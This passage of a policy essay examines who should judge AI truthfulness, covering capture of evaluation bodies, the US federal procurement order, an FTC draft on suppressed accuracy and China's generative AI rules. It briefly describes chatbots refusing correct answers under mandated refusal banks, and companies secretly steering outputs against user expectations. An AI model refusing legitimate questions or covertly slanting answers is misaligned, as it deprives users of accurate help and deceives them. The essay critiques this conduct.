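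But precedent also restrains people who want to distort the truth. If judges can reopen any question, a new government can appoint judges who quickly reverse a correct ruling about the water. One compromise is to let anyone reopen a question but require judges who reverse a ruling to publish the new evidence or the mistake they found in the old reasoning. AI judges would need separate checks, because if they were trained on past rulings, they might repeat those rulings even when told to ignore precedent.

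Evans and colleagues also suggest having several evaluation bodies, so that no single group controls the answer. They recognise that this makes it more likely that someone captures at least one of them. But the reader who raised the party-line objection thought biased groups had already captured almost all such bodies to some degree, so having more of them would improve the chance that one remains independent.

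Both can be right. Suppose there are five bodies, and each has an independent 30% chance of capture by people who want the same false answer. The chance that at least one is captured is 83%, and the chance that at least one stays independent is 99.8%. The effect of capture depends on how the bodies' decisions are combined. A single captured body can block a true statement if a chatbot needs approval from all five, or let propaganda through if approval from any one is enough. Under majority rule, the captors control the decision about 16% of the time, compared with 30% with only one body. But if each body's chance of capture is 70%, majority rule raises the captors' chance of control to 84%. Capture is also unlikely to be independent when one government funds or licenses all five.

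Evans and colleagues suggest that decentralised bodies modelled on Wikipedia or prediction markets might be harder to capture, because they depend on many scattered, hard-to-identify people. The same reader saw Wikipedia as an exception to the general pattern, but thought it was partly captured too. This anonymity also makes it harder to notice when one organisation controls many of the participants.

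The last safeguard is to exempt human speech from the rules. People could still argue that the water is polluted even if no chatbot would say so. Evans and colleagues worry that the rules might spread anyway, for example if people needed their AI assistants to confirm whatever they said. A more ordinary problem is that people increasingly write with AI. A resident may be free to publish a leaflet about the pollution, but it will take her longer if every chatbot refuses to help. Evans and colleagues thought AI might eventually produce most meaningful communication. If so, the exemption would protect less and less of public debate.

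### What governments have done

Governments in the United States and China have written rules that mention truth or accuracy. None of the three rules in the table depends mainly on what an AI system believes.

| Rule | Status | Who judges? | Test | Main target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order on federal purchases, July 2025 | In force, with guidance due to lapse in December 2027 | The agency buying the model | Vendors' documents and users' complaints | Truth and viewpoint |
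| Draft US policy statement, July 2026 | A proposal, with comments closed on 31 July 2026 | The FTC, and courts if a company contests the case | Whether a company steered outputs away from what users expect without telling them | Undisclosed aims, especially ideological ones |
| China's measures on generative AI, 2023 | Took effect in August 2023 | The internet regulator and other authorities | Security assessments and content tests | Accuracy and viewpoint |

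*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an order President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, lets federal agencies buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars them from slanting their answers towards dogmas "such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

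The first principle resembles the standard that Evans and colleagues propose, but the order's examples go beyond factual errors. One is an image model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings, which is an error if the user wanted a historical picture. Another is a model's claim that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. This is a moral judgement that an evaluator couldn't settle by checking facts. The order also treats the use of concepts such as unconscious bias as part of DEI, so a model that accurately summarised research on it might still attract a complaint.

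Agency heads decide which models comply. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued their instructions in December 2025, in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. Agencies must ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, user guides, and a way to report outputs that break the principles. They may also ask for system prompts, tests of political bias, and scores for honesty or accuracy. The guidance sets no maximum error rate and no procedure for deciding whether a disputed answer is true. If a vendor won't correct a violation, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model.

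Certification under the guidance is mostly paperwork. Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Self-evaluation makes it harder for officials to impose a list of approved facts. But a vendor that can't tell which answers might lose it a contract has a reason to avoid any answer an official could dislike.

A second order, in December 2025, gave the FTC 90 days to explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require changes to AI models' truthful outputs, according to Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*. The FTC published a draft, *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, on 1 July 2026. In it, the FTC warns that a company may be deceiving consumers if it steers an AI system contrary to their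 reasonable expectations, even if it does so to comply with state law.

Like the selection definition of an AI lie, this test depends on what a company steered its system towards. Ordinary hallucinations don't count, as Mondaq's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement On AI Accuracy* (2026) explains. A company can avoid liability by telling users about its aims, but a notice buried in the terms of service may not be enough. Mondaq's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* adds that the company's motive makes no difference. On that reading, the draft would seem to cover a chatbot that a shop secretly trained to favour sales over accuracy, as well as one with a political slant.

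The FTC's main example is political. When it announced the draft, the FTC (2026) claimed that Colorado's AI law appears to coerce companies into altering outputs to advance the state's ideological objectives. The law is meant to prevent AI systems from disadvantaging particular groups, for instance in hiring.

It can be hard to tell whether such a law makes a system less accurate. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026) argues that the FTC misunderstands how developers build AI systems and what "accurate" means. Suppose a developer trains a system on the past hiring decisions of managers who often rejected good applicants from one group. If the system ranks applicants as the managers would, it accurately predicts whom they would hire but not who would do the job well. Adjusting the ranking to comply with state law could make it better or worse at identifying good workers. The FTC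 would have to decide what the ranking was supposed to predict before it could call the adjustment a distortion.

Critics of this draft have raised the capture objection again. In comments filed with two other campaign groups, the digital rights organisation EFF (2026) argues that the statement would make the FTC an arbiter of which AI outputs are accurate enough, in violation of the First Amendment. The groups also fear that officials could use its vague wording to put informal pressure on developers. On 3 August, after the comment period had closed, Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, were still urging the agency to withdraw the statement.

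The objection is partly fair. The FTC would not punish wrong answers as such, and a company could keep a slant that it clearly disclosed. But to prove that a company had steered a model away from accuracy, the FTC would often have to decide what the accurate answer was. It would also choose which companies to investigate, so it could favour one political side even if it made no factual mistakes.

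China regulates accuracy and political content together. In April 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft rules that would have required generated content to be true and accurate. The final Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services are more realistic, because they only require providers to take effective steps to improve accuracy and reliability. They also require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that damages the country's image. Services that can influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms.

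In February 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee issued a technical document that shows how providers can test for compliance. It lists inaccuracy as a risk in sensitive services such as medical information, and describes it as serious conflict with scientific common sense or mainstream understanding. A correct but unpopular medical claim could fail that test. Providers must also keep a bank of at least 500 questions that their model should refuse to answer, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. If one of those questions concerned the polluted water, a chatbot would be expected to refuse even if it could give a correct, carefully hedged answer.
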